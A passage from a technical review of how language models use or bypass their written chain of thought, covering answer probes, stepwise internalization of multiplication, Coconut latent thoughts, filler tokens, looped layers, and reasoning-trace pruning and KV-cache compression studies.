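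Even a probe that passes this test may not show what the model would answer. In the addition experiments with Olmo-3-7B, Dalton also asked the model for its answer at successive points in the chain. Its preferred answer changed considerably along the way and usually settled on the correct one only near the end. Dalton therefore recommends comparing a probe's prediction with the answer the model prefers at that point, and checking whether the preference lasts. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds that a probe placed just before the model names a candidate answer may be detecting that upcoming mention.

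A model may give the same answer with and without a chain of thought only because the question was easy. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that the answers match mostly when the model's initial belief is strong, and that unfaithful reasoning is more common when that belief is weak.

A chain that argues against a model's early answer can still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could evidently answer without it. But replacing it with an incorrect chain changed more than half of every model's answers on the anachronisms task, even though their probes could read the early answer there almost perfectly.

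Two experiments would distinguish whether the model's early state affects its answer through the written reasoning or by a separate route. Suppose the model answers no to a question, but steering makes it write a chain of reasoning for yes. In the first experiment, the model reads this chain without steering. If it answers yes, the text alone can carry the change. In the second, the model reads its original chain for no, and only its state at the end of the question is steered. If it now answers yes, the early state affects the answer without passing through the text, as post-hoc rationalization requires. Both routes may operate at once.

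Neither steering study separated steering's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning, because both kept steering while the model wrote. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping before the final answer phrase, which would at least rule out direct steering of the answer tokens. Their results may also not carry over to models trained to reason. In the one such model they tested, probes could predict the final answer early with some success, but steering rarely changed it.

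## What replaces written steps when a model is trained to drop them

Researchers usually can't say how a pretrained model learned to settle on its answer early. But they can train a model to drop its written steps and then look for where it does the computation. The model might store intermediate results in the cache at earlier positions, or pass them forward as vectors instead of words. It might also learn a shortcut that doesn't need them.

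### Deleting the steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, take a model that already writes full solutions and keep training it while deleting tokens from the beginning of each solution, a method they call stepwise internalization. They write every number with its digits reversed, so the solution to 12 × 34 is 84 + 063 (the partial products 48 and 360) and the answer, 408, is written 804. The model first trains on the whole solution, then on "4 + 063", then on "+ 063", until it has to write 804 straight after the question.

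If x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the solution tokens and y is the answer, then after s deletions training minimises

−log P(zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ, y | x)

Each deletion abruptly changes what the model has to predict. The optimizer scales its updates using past gradients, which are then out of date, so Deng and colleagues reset it each time. About 2% of the time they also delete more tokens than scheduled, to prepare the model for the next stage. On seven-digit multiplication, accuracy fell when they left out either measure, deleted twice as fast, or deleted from the end of the solution.

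| Model and task | With written steps | Trained to answer directly | Steps internalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4 × 4 digits | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 × 5 digits | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 × 9 digits | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 68% | 38% | 51% |

A written solution to a nine-digit multiplication problem has 246 tokens, and dropping them made the model 11 times faster. On 11 × 11 digit multiplication, the model could no longer internalize every step, but with part of the solution deleted it stayed above 70% accuracy at four times the speed. Word problems were harder to internalize, and Phi-3 3.8B gained only three points on them over direct training.

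Multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰, so a fixed-depth network can represent the solution. The multiplication results are therefore consistent with the limits on fixed-depth networks, and the failure of direct training must have another cause.

### How a two-layer network multiplies

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks with the same design, two layers of four attention heads. The network trained with stepwise internalization solved every test problem multiplying two four-digit numbers, while the one trained directly solved fewer than 1%. A directly trained network with 12 layers did no better.

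Call the digits of the factors a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃, starting with the units. Digit k of the answer depends on a running sum:

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1

The digit is the remainder of ĉₖ after dividing by 10, and the next carry is the rest. For 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965 this gives:

| k | Products aᵢbⱼ | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
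| 1 | 1×1, 3×5 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 1×0, 3×1, 3×5 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 1×5, 3×0, 3×1, 8×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 3×5, 3×0, 8×1 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 3×5, 8×0 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Bai and colleagues swapped single digits in the question to see which answer digits this affected. In the successful network, each swap affected the answer digits that depend on the swapped digit. In the failed network, some swaps did not affect the middle answer digits that they should have. A probe also predicted the running sum much more accurately from the successful network.

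The successful network spreads the products over positions it has already passed:

1. In the first layer, heads attend to pairs of digits, one from each factor, and leave the result in the residual stream at whatever position they are working from.
2. When the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the few positions that hold the pairs it needs.

For digit 2 of the answer, the second layer reads from six positions. The position of b₀ holds the pair (a₂, b₀). The position of b₂ holds the pairs (a₁, b₁) and (a₀, b₂). The position of the first written digit, c₀, holds two pairs for the carry, (a₁, b₀) and (a₀, b₁). The paths form a shallow tree with the answer digit at the top and the question digits at the bottom. The written digits therefore partly serve to store values unrelated to those digits, much as Li found decisions stored on punctuation marks.

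A first-layer head that gives weight α to one digit and 1 − α to the other outputs αA + (1 − α)B, where A and B are vectors for the two digits. The outputs for all hundred digit pairs form a Minkowski sum, with ten clusters that are each a small copy of the overall shape. The output identifies the pair, but something nonlinear, presumably an MLP, still has to multiply the digits. Bai and colleagues don't trace that step.

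In the network's final hidden states, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism. Even digits are on one pentagonal face and odd digits on the other, and digits that differ by 5 are at matching corners. Six functions of the digit n describe these states almost completely: a constant, (−1)ⁿ, and the sine and cosine of 2πn/10 and 2πn/5. All six have the same value at n and n + 10, which is convenient when the output is a remainder modulo 10. The failed network's states showed no obvious pattern.

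Most of this evidence comes from attention maps and probes. Bai and colleagues didn't switch off individual branches of the tree, so they haven't shown that each one is necessary. Their explanation of the failure has stronger support, because they used it to fix the training.

### Why direct training misses the solution

During direct training, the network learned digits 0, 1 and 7 first and digit 2 later. It never learned digits 3 to 6 reliably, even though by then they provided the only training signal. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights improves it, and lacked the connections between distant digits needed for the middle of the answer.

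They tested this by also training two second-layer heads to predict the running sum ĉₖ at every answer digit, with a squared-error penalty. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. It formed a similar attention tree and one head that attended to all the relevant digits at once. The method requires knowing in advance which intermediate value matters, so it doesn't carry over directly to other tasks.

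Stepwise internalization may work for a similar reason. After each deletion, the model still has to predict later solution tokens that depend on the deleted ones, so it can learn to compute one missing piece at a time. Direct training gives it only the final digits to learn from. The star graphs posed the same problem, since the network had to learn a whole sequence of lookups before any of them improved its predictions.

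*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the problem is the layout. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a 321-parameter model that repeats a local rule is enough. The distant connections would then come from writing the numbers in a line.

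### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method in which the model takes extra reasoning steps without writing them out. The model writes ordinary text except between two special markers, where it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Each such input, called a latent thought, consists of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, whereas a written token from that model's vocabulary of 50,257 carries at most about 16 bits.

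The training resembles stepwise internalization. At stage k, latent thoughts replace the first k written steps, and the model learns to predict the rest of the text. The training does not require a latent thought to summarise the step it replaces.

Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. A ProsQA question contains statements such as "Every dax is a wug", and the model has to find a route through the graph these statements form to decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The last four rows show Coconut and versions of it with one feature changed.

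| Training and test format | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Direct answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut, with latent thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Latent thoughts, but no stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On GSM8K, the latent thoughts helped, though less than written steps. On ProsQA, almost all the gain came from training in stages, since a model trained that way did nearly as well without latent thoughts.

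Hao and colleagues interpreted the latent thoughts on ProsQA as a breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a graph at the same time. When they made the model switch to words after one latent thought, it spread its probability over several next nodes, with 0.33 on the most likely. After two, it put 0.87 on a single node, which descended from a different branch than the one it had favored after one.

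### Searching a graph with one vector

There is a proof that a network could search this way. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, consider a directed graph, a start node and two candidate goals, exactly one of which the start can reach. Their two-layer transformer finds it in D latent thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter, the longest distance between two connected nodes. Thought c is

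t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c

where V_c is the set of nodes reachable within c steps and u_v is the embedding of node v. Each thought expands the set as follows:

1. The first layer copies the source and target of every edge to a marker that ends the edge.
2. In the second layer, the thought attends to all edges whose source is in its set and collects their targets.
3. The MLP removes weak signals and gives the remaining nodes equal weight.

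In the small tree from the path-finding experiments, with edges 7→3, 7→1, 3→8 and 3→5, a search from 7 gives the sets {7}, then {7, 3, 1}, then {7, 3, 1, 8, 5}. If the candidates are 8 and 6, the network compares both with the vector for the last set and answers 8. A written search would have to visit the branches one after another.

The best method known for a fixed-depth network using written tokens needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes. Nobody has proved that fewer written steps are impossible, so the theorem doesn't establish a strict advantage. The construction also uses a separate direction for each token, so the vectors have to be about as wide as the vocabulary.

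Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on a version of ProsQA, using vectors in place of written steps. It solved nearly every problem, while networks using written steps solved about 75% with two layers and 83% with 12. As in the construction, the vector-based network's second layer gave more weight to edges leaving reachable nodes. A follow-up, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), studies how training produces these vectors.

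### Whether trained models use their latent thoughts

Models fine-tuned from a pretrained network behave differently. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, removed the latent thoughts from Coconut versions of GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models, and accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. Using the logit lens, they found that the latent thoughts favoured the final answer from the start, whereas a model with written steps favoured the next node on the path until the last step. They conclude that the fine-tuned model finds the answer in one pass and copies it through the thoughts.

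Networks trained from scratch did depend on their thoughts. Without them, a two-layer network's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. This may be because these networks had learned to name a different node depending on the number of thoughts, so some of the drop may reflect an unfamiliar format. Width mattered more than depth. With about 15 million parameters each, a wide two-layer network reached 96.0% and a narrow 12-layer one 72.4%.

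In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined the role of the training data by training each model to answer directly, with written steps and with latent thoughts, so all three modes had the same training. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, Coconut's latent thoughts gave no advantage over direct answers. On GSM8K problems, latent thoughts helped by more than a point in only one of four models, which gained 5.9 points. That model used CODI, a related method that trains a network with latent thoughts to match the hidden state that written steps produce just before the answer.

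The search pattern in the thoughts isn't specific to Coconut either. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control with Coconut's training stages but fixed thought tokens, so no thought took the previous one's output as its input. The control showed the same signs of breadth-first search. On arithmetic, its hidden states matched the correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did.

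For arithmetic, the thoughts do affect the answer. When Aswal and colleagues removed them, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. But a Coconut variant that had occasionally trained on other stages improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without its thoughts. Large drops may therefore occur partly because the model never practised answering without thoughts, which would reconcile these results with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's.

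Intermediate results are often readable. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's problems, a person solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Reading Coconut's thoughts through the unembedding gave 30, then 40, then 70. Across four models, a complete correct calculation was present in 65–93% of the problems answered correctly (counting numbers from the question as operands) and in 24–36% of the others. Random calculations from other problems turned up in at most 8% of problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that the link between these calculations and correct answers is a correlation.

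### How many steps the thoughts carry out

A task whose steps can be done in only one order gives a clearer test. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) used CODI to train a three-layer network with six latent thoughts on the polynomial task from the iteration-head experiments, which follows the rule sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 modulo 50.

With two updates, the intermediate state s₂ was readable throughout the thoughts. To see where it mattered, Liang and Pan gave the network a wrong x₂ and then restored activations from a correct run. Restoring them at the marker that opens the thoughts brought accuracy back to 100%. Restoring them at the first thought recovered about 80%, at the second about 70%, and at later ones nothing. Information from the last input, x₃, went directly to the answer position without passing through the thoughts. So the network did one update early and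 the other at the end, and the later thoughts contributed little.

With three updates, the network formed both intermediate states. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so which of the two came before no longer affects the result. Many updates lose information this way, and the final state often depends on only the last few inputs. Modulo a prime, multiplying by anything except zero keeps all states distinct. On such tasks, accuracy dropped and the intermediate states were mostly unreadable.

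Latent thoughts also influence later ones differently than written steps do. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one thought at a time with zeros. This changed up to about 20% of answers on GSM8K, with higher rates in a few models, and mostly under 10% on commonsense questions. In models that wrote their steps, a change to one step mainly affected the next, as Dalton found for long addition. In latent models, the effect often skipped several thoughts, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early thought straight to the last.

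Adding latent thoughts doesn't seem to improve accuracy by itself. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut's accuracy on grade-school maths stayed between 31% and 34% as the number of thoughts rose from 6 to 21. Its training may be part of the problem. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that Coconut's reasoning pattern collapses at test time and that modifying its training improved accuracy substantially.

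### Dots and pause tokens

A filler token, such as a dot, is the same whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. The network can still compute something at the dot's position and leave it in the cache for higher layers at later positions. Filler therefore adds room for parallel work but no serial rounds. For example, to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, a network could test different triples at different dots and combine the results at the end.

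*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use dots in place of written steps, but only if they also train on written solutions that split into parallel parts. When the training solutions adapted to each problem, the networks mostly did no better with dots than without. Goyal and colleagues (2023) inserted a learnable pause token at random places during pretraining, which improved results on many tasks. Adding the token only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

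The assistant that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 gained nothing from filler dots, but some newer models benefit from them without any special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 improved from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. On adding two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 rose only from 21% to 24%. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler before the question didn't help.

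With filler, the answer position attended less to the question and more to the filler, which in turn attended to the question. For sums of two facts, the logit lens showed the first fact at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts still appeared but the sum did not.

To test whether the answer depends on this content, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that added the same number to different facts and moved the cache entries of 100 dots from the first question to the second. When the model then answered the second question, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the candidate tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases, so it also relied on other positions.

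In the equations task, the intermediate values appeared across the filler dots in the same layer order as when the model answered immediately. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler looks more like a single pass spread over many positions than like a chain of thought.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer gets more depth by sending its residual streams through the same layers several times before producing a token. The result of each pass stays in the stream at every position, so the next pass can read it from the first layer on. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can decide whether one node in a graph reaches another. Looping is one way to provide that depth without adding weights.

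The benefit of looping varies. Looping improved McLeish and colleagues' addition networks, but Zhang and colleagues' state-tracking networks still failed with it, though on longer sequences than without it. Shalev Merin's probes of the looped model Ouro-1.4B showed that a value can be readable inside such a model without the loops having computed it.

### Where each route keeps its results

The last column gives the maximum number of rounds that can depend on one another in a 12-layer network with six written tokens, six dots, six latent thoughts or six loops.

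| Route | Where an intermediate result is stored | How the network reads it back | Serial rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | In a token, and in the cache at its position | From the first layer | 84 |
| Internalized steps | In the cache at positions of the question and answer | Only from layers above the one that computed it | 12 |
| Filler or pause tokens | In the cache at the filler positions | Only from layers above the one that computed it | 12 |
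| Latent thoughts | In a vector that becomes the next input | From the first layer | 84 |
| Looped layers | In the residual stream at every position | In the next pass through the same layers | 72 |

How many of its available rounds a model uses depends on its training. The fine-tuned Coconut version of GPT-2 Small has 84 rounds available on ProsQA with latent thoughts and 12 without latent thoughts, but it answers just as accurately with 12.

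## What pruning and compressing reasoning traces shows about rereading

The models trained on internalized or latent steps do not write out a chain. Engineers more often remove only part of the chain, because each token takes time to generate and its keys and values take up memory until the model finishes writing. Removing tokens also tests whether later steps need to reread them. If removing a token doesn't change the outcome, the later steps either didn't need to reread it or found its content elsewhere. How much this result shows depends on how the token was removed.

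### Four ways to remove a step

Suppose a model writes "17 + 25 = 42" on one line and "42 + 38 = 80" on the next. An experimenter can take the first line away in four ways:

| Operation | What happens to the first line | What it shows if the model still answers 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting text | The model processes a text that never contained it | The question and the remaining text are enough |
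| Training on shortened chains | The model learns not to write it | A model can learn to manage without it, perhaps by adding internally |
| Discarding cache entries | Its keys and values vanish partway through generation | Nothing the model wrote after that moment had to read it |
| Masking attention | It stays in the text, but later positions can't attend to it | The later text contains what the answer needs |

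By the time a program discards a cache entry, later positions may already have read it. Once the second line repeats the 42 and gives the new total, 80, losing the first line does no harm, although the model may have needed it to write the second. The copy doesn't have to be visible in the text, as with the decisions that Li found stored on punctuation marks.

Deleting text is a stricter test because the network recomputes every later position without the deleted tokens. Later hidden states therefore carry no information from those tokens, though the remaining text may repeat their content. As with ablations, a model may fail under any of the four operations only because its input is unlike its training data.

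### Deleting words and sentences from a finished chain

In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) shortened solutions one token at a time. In each round, they used a model to measure how probable the remaining reasoning and the answer were after each possible deletion, then removed the token whose deletion left them most probable.

Pruning the reasoning chains for 1,000 GSM8K problems removed pronouns and other referring words first, and numbers and symbols in equations last. It removed arithmetic described in words before arithmetic written in symbols. Scores from the complete chain predicted later deletions less well than scores recomputed on the shortened chain, so the ranking of what to remove changed as the chain shrank. Redundancy would have this effect, because if a number appears twice, either copy can be removed, but not both.

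A small network predicted the deletion scores from the attention each token received at each head, with a correlation of 0.88 on new problems. Attention therefore contains information about which tokens matter, but the network had to learn which heads to use.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deleted whole sentences from the longer reasoning chains of five models. They kept only maths problems that a model usually got wrong without reasoning. They removed sentences that gave the answer away and cut each chain off where the model could first answer reliably. Then they deleted sentences one by one, as long as the remaining text was still plausible and the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts.

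On average, 18% to 31% of the sentences were enough. Trying deletions in a random order left only slightly more, 22% to 33%. Many different small selections therefore seem to be enough, probably because long reasoning repeats itself. As with the shuffled rationales, the model may still have needed the deleted sentences to write the ones that remain.

Probes could also predict with at least 80% accuracy whether a sentence was removable, using only activations from that sentence and the text before it.

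### Training models to write shorter chains

In *TokenSkip*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the tokens of correct solutions with a separate language model trained on GPT-4's judgements of which words matter. They kept the highest-scoring tokens and fine-tuned the original model on the shortened solutions. A solution to a problem about people's ages then ends "Marcus 21, Leo's age 2 x 21 = 42", without words such as "so" and "since".

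Llama-3.1-8B lost some accuracy as its chains got shorter:

| Tokens kept | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens written | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 86.2% | 213 | 48.6% | 503 |
| 70% | 82.5% | 150 | 46.7% | 349 |
| 50% | 78.2% | 113 | 40.2% | 292 |

After learning to skip words in its reasoning, Qwen2.5-14B shortened its GSM8K solutions from 313 tokens to 181, and its accuracy fell by less than 0.4 points. Similarly, the multiplication model did as well when trained on chains containing only operands and results. However, a model that has learned to skip a word may now do internally what the word once helped it do, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the original model read that word.

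Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, chose the tokens by their estimated effect on the answer. One score approximates how much the answer's probability falls when the token's internal state is erased from the full chain. The other approximates how much it rises when that state alone is inserted into a run without a chain. The two scores ranked tokens almost independently (correlation −0.07). In one example, intermediate numbers scored high on the first measure, and words about buying and spending scored high on the second. A token can apparently be useful either because later steps need its value or because it calls up the right context.

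When the combined score kept half of all tokens, it kept 75% of the numbers and 66% of the operators. A score that traces attention through the layers kept only 22% of the numbers. After training on traces pruned with the combined score, Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.4 points on GSM8K and wrote 21% fewer tokens. With H2O, a score that favours tokens receiving the most attention, it lost 45.2 points with a similar reduction in tokens.

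H2O was designed for discarding cache entries, and it works much better for that than for shortening the text of a reasoning chain. This may be because a heavily attended comma's cache entry can hold a useful summary of the preceding sentence, which is lost when the comma is kept only as text.

### Discarding keys and values during generation

Cache methods usually set a budget, the number of past tokens whose keys and values each attention head may keep. When the cache is full, the method discards some entries according to a rule, and the model continues generating with the rest.

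One obvious rule is to keep whatever recent tokens attend to most, as the method SnapKV does. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *R-KV*, found that this wastes space on repetition. In one problem, a reasoning model rechecked 13 times that 10% of 30 students is 3, and SnapKV kept many of these near-identical passages because they attended to one another. R-KV scores each token i by

Zᵢ = λIᵢ − (1 − λ)Rᵢ

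where I measures the attention the token receives, R measures how similar its key is to the other keys, and λ is 0.1. Among very similar tokens, the method protects the most recent ones.

With this rule, a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning matched its full-cache accuracy on MATH-500 with 1,024 cache entries, about 34% of an average solution. On the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it needed 1,536 entries, about 10% of an average solution. So at any given moment the model could do without most of what it had written, provided the cache kept the right entries.

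Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, tested the same model with smaller budgets and got a very different ranking:

| Method | What it keeps | GSM8K, 128 entries | GSM8K, 512 entries | MATH-500, 128 entries | MATH-500, 512 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few tokens and the most recent ones | 6% | 56% | 3% | 29% |
| H2O | Recent tokens and those with the most attention so far | 37% | 61% | 20% | 36% |
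| SnapKV, adapted to generated text | Tokens that recent positions attend to | 72% | 72% | 42% | 41% |
| R-KV | Attended tokens, minus near-duplicates | 5% | 17% | 3% | 2% |
| Full cache | Everything | 70% | 70% | 46% | 46% |

At the smallest budget, the model clearly needed something from further back than a recent window. The comparison between SnapKV and R-KV is less certain. Both teams had to adapt SnapKV to generated text, and R-KV beat it by up to 40 points in Cai and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues' SnapKV results barely change between 128 and 512 entries, which suggests that the stated budget wasn't what limited the model.

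Which reasoning tokens a method discards may matter little. *Random Attention* (2026) found that keeping the prompt and discarding reasoning tokens at random, separately in each head, matched the strongest methods across four models and six tasks. If heads lose different tokens, information lost in one head may still be available in another, and the model has often restated it anyway. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that adding randomness improved accuracy, but that discarding the small fraction of entries with unusually large value vectors sent models into repetitive loops.

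A model can also keep its accuracy but write more. With R-KV keeping 2,048 entries, the model in the *AbridgeKV* experiments generated 69% more tokens than with a full cache, and 56% of its solutions hit the length limit. *AvoKV-E* (2026) describes models that redo finished work after losing part of it. If a model has to work out a value again, it needed the discarded entry, even though the final answer is the same.

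Accuracy fell when the length limit was tight. *Back from the Future* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 4,096 entries and at most 16,384 output tokens on 90 AIME problems. Accuracy dropped from 50.0% to 36.7% with the best method and to between 14.4% and 33.3% with the others. That budget is more than twice the one that sufficed for Cai and colleagues' model on the 2024 AIME. The models, problems and length limits differ, so there is no general figure for how much of a trace a model needs.

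Removing passages can even improve accuracy. In *Think Clearly*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) interrupted the model every 200 tokens with an instruction to stop thinking and summarise. They measured which earlier passages the end-of-thinking marker attended to, discarded cache entries from the least attended passages, deleted the instruction and let the model continue. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 63.4% for a reasoning-trained Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the largest gains came from AIME sets of only 30 problems, where a ten-point gain means three more problems solved. The average cache was only 3% smaller, so the result suggests that a few abandoned attempts can distract a model, not that most of the trace is useless.

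Researchers also prune reasoning traces before training models on them. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) maps which steps depend on which, then removes reviews that lead nowhere or verify a conclusion again.

### Masking attention to chosen sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, blocked all attention to one sentence at a time, in every layer, while leaving the text and cache intact. They measured how much this changed the predictions for each later sentence. The model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the traces averaged 144 sentences.

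In one trace, the model was asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first proposed 20, then calculated 19 another way. Blocking sentence 12, where it decided to recheck the 20, affected sentence 43, where it noticed the mismatch, and sentence 66, where it explained the error. Blocking sentence 32, which gives the number's decimal value, affected the later sentences that verified that value. So a model sometimes uses a sentence it wrote dozens of sentences earlier. In Dalton's long additions, blocking a step mainly affected the next one.

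Bogdan and colleagues compared the masking results with a separate test, in which they replaced a sentence and let the model continue from there. The two measures of influence correlated only weakly, at 0.20 on average. Masking a sentence leaves in place the later text that the model wrote while it could still see that sentence, so the two tests measure partly different things.

One study found receiver heads, which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads mostly attend to sentences that state plans, express doubt or check a result, and hardly at all to calculations. Switching them off lowered accuracy more than switching off random heads. This is evidence that rereading is selective, but it comes from only 20 traces of 10 problems. A sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it gets.

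The pruning studies, in which numbers and operators were pruned last, don't necessarily contradict the preference for plans, because the measurements cover different distances. Bogdan and colleagues counted only attention between sentences at least four places apart, whereas a calculation usually takes its inputs from nearby text. Plans also matter most while the model is deciding what to write next. Once the chain is complete, the calculations a plan led to are already there, so deleting the plan has little effect.

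*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) describes other heads, in the middle layers of three distilled R1 models, whose attention moves through the reasoning text in order as the model writes its final solution. In web search agents, attention goes mainly to the model's own earlier reasoning. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports that the latest search result received about 10% of attention, the one before it 1.7%, and older ones about 0.7% each. Hiding old results often preserved accuracy, but not in every setting.

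### What average accuracy can hide

Compression can damage some abilities while overall scores hold, as the survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) warns. If 5 problems out of 100 depend on a number the model stated once, thousands of tokens earlier, a compression method that fails on all five loses at most five points, and small gains elsewhere could cancel the loss. *Random Attention* identifies facts that appear only once as the case where careful selection still matters, but adds that reasoning seldom produces them. The number planted in the *AbridgeKV* tests was such a fact, and the model never recalled it once its block's entries were removed.

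In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) compared tasks that differ in this respect. After Qwen3-8B had reasoned with a full cache, they compressed the cache of the finished reasoning, usually to 256 tokens, and let the model write its solution and answer. One of the tasks, RULER, requires finding and combining exact facts from texts of 32,000 tokens.

| Cache | AIME accuracy | Correct AIME answers with flawed solutions | RULER accuracy |
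|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 67.4% | 4.3% | 78.9% |
| All tokens, stored at 2-bit precision | 67.4% | 4.5% | 64.3% |
| SnapKV | 50.0% | 65.5% | 59.5% |
| R-KV | 49.6% | 58.7% | 31.5% |
| StreamingLLM | 20.0% | 23.5% | 32.7% |
| No reasoning at all | 18.9% | 4.8% | 47.9% |

R-KV and SnapKV did equally well on AIME, but R-KV's score dropped far more on RULER. Ai and colleagues attribute such drops to missing evidence. However, their procedure left the question in the cache, and the model scored lower with R-KV than without any reasoning, so the damaged trace may also have misled the model.

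On AIME, compression often preserved the answer but not the argument. Ai and colleagues looked at problems where the model gave the same correct answer with the full and compressed caches and its full-cache solution was sound. With SnapKV, 64.8% of the solutions to these problems were flawed, compared with 4.2% when the cache kept every token at low precision. In almost all of SnapKV's flawed solutions, the model built a derivation around an answer it already had. A model can easily retrieve a trace's conclusion from a few cache entries, but a proof needs many values from different places in the trace.

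Models answered correctly less often when the cache was compressed during reasoning than when it was compressed afterward. On the 2026 AIME, compression during reasoning reduced accuracy from 56.7% to 26.7% with SnapKV and to 6.7% with StreamingLLM. When the reasoning was already finished, larger cache budgets, up to 8,192 tokens, restored much of the lost accuracy, but at every budget tested the AIME solutions contained more flaws than with a full cache.
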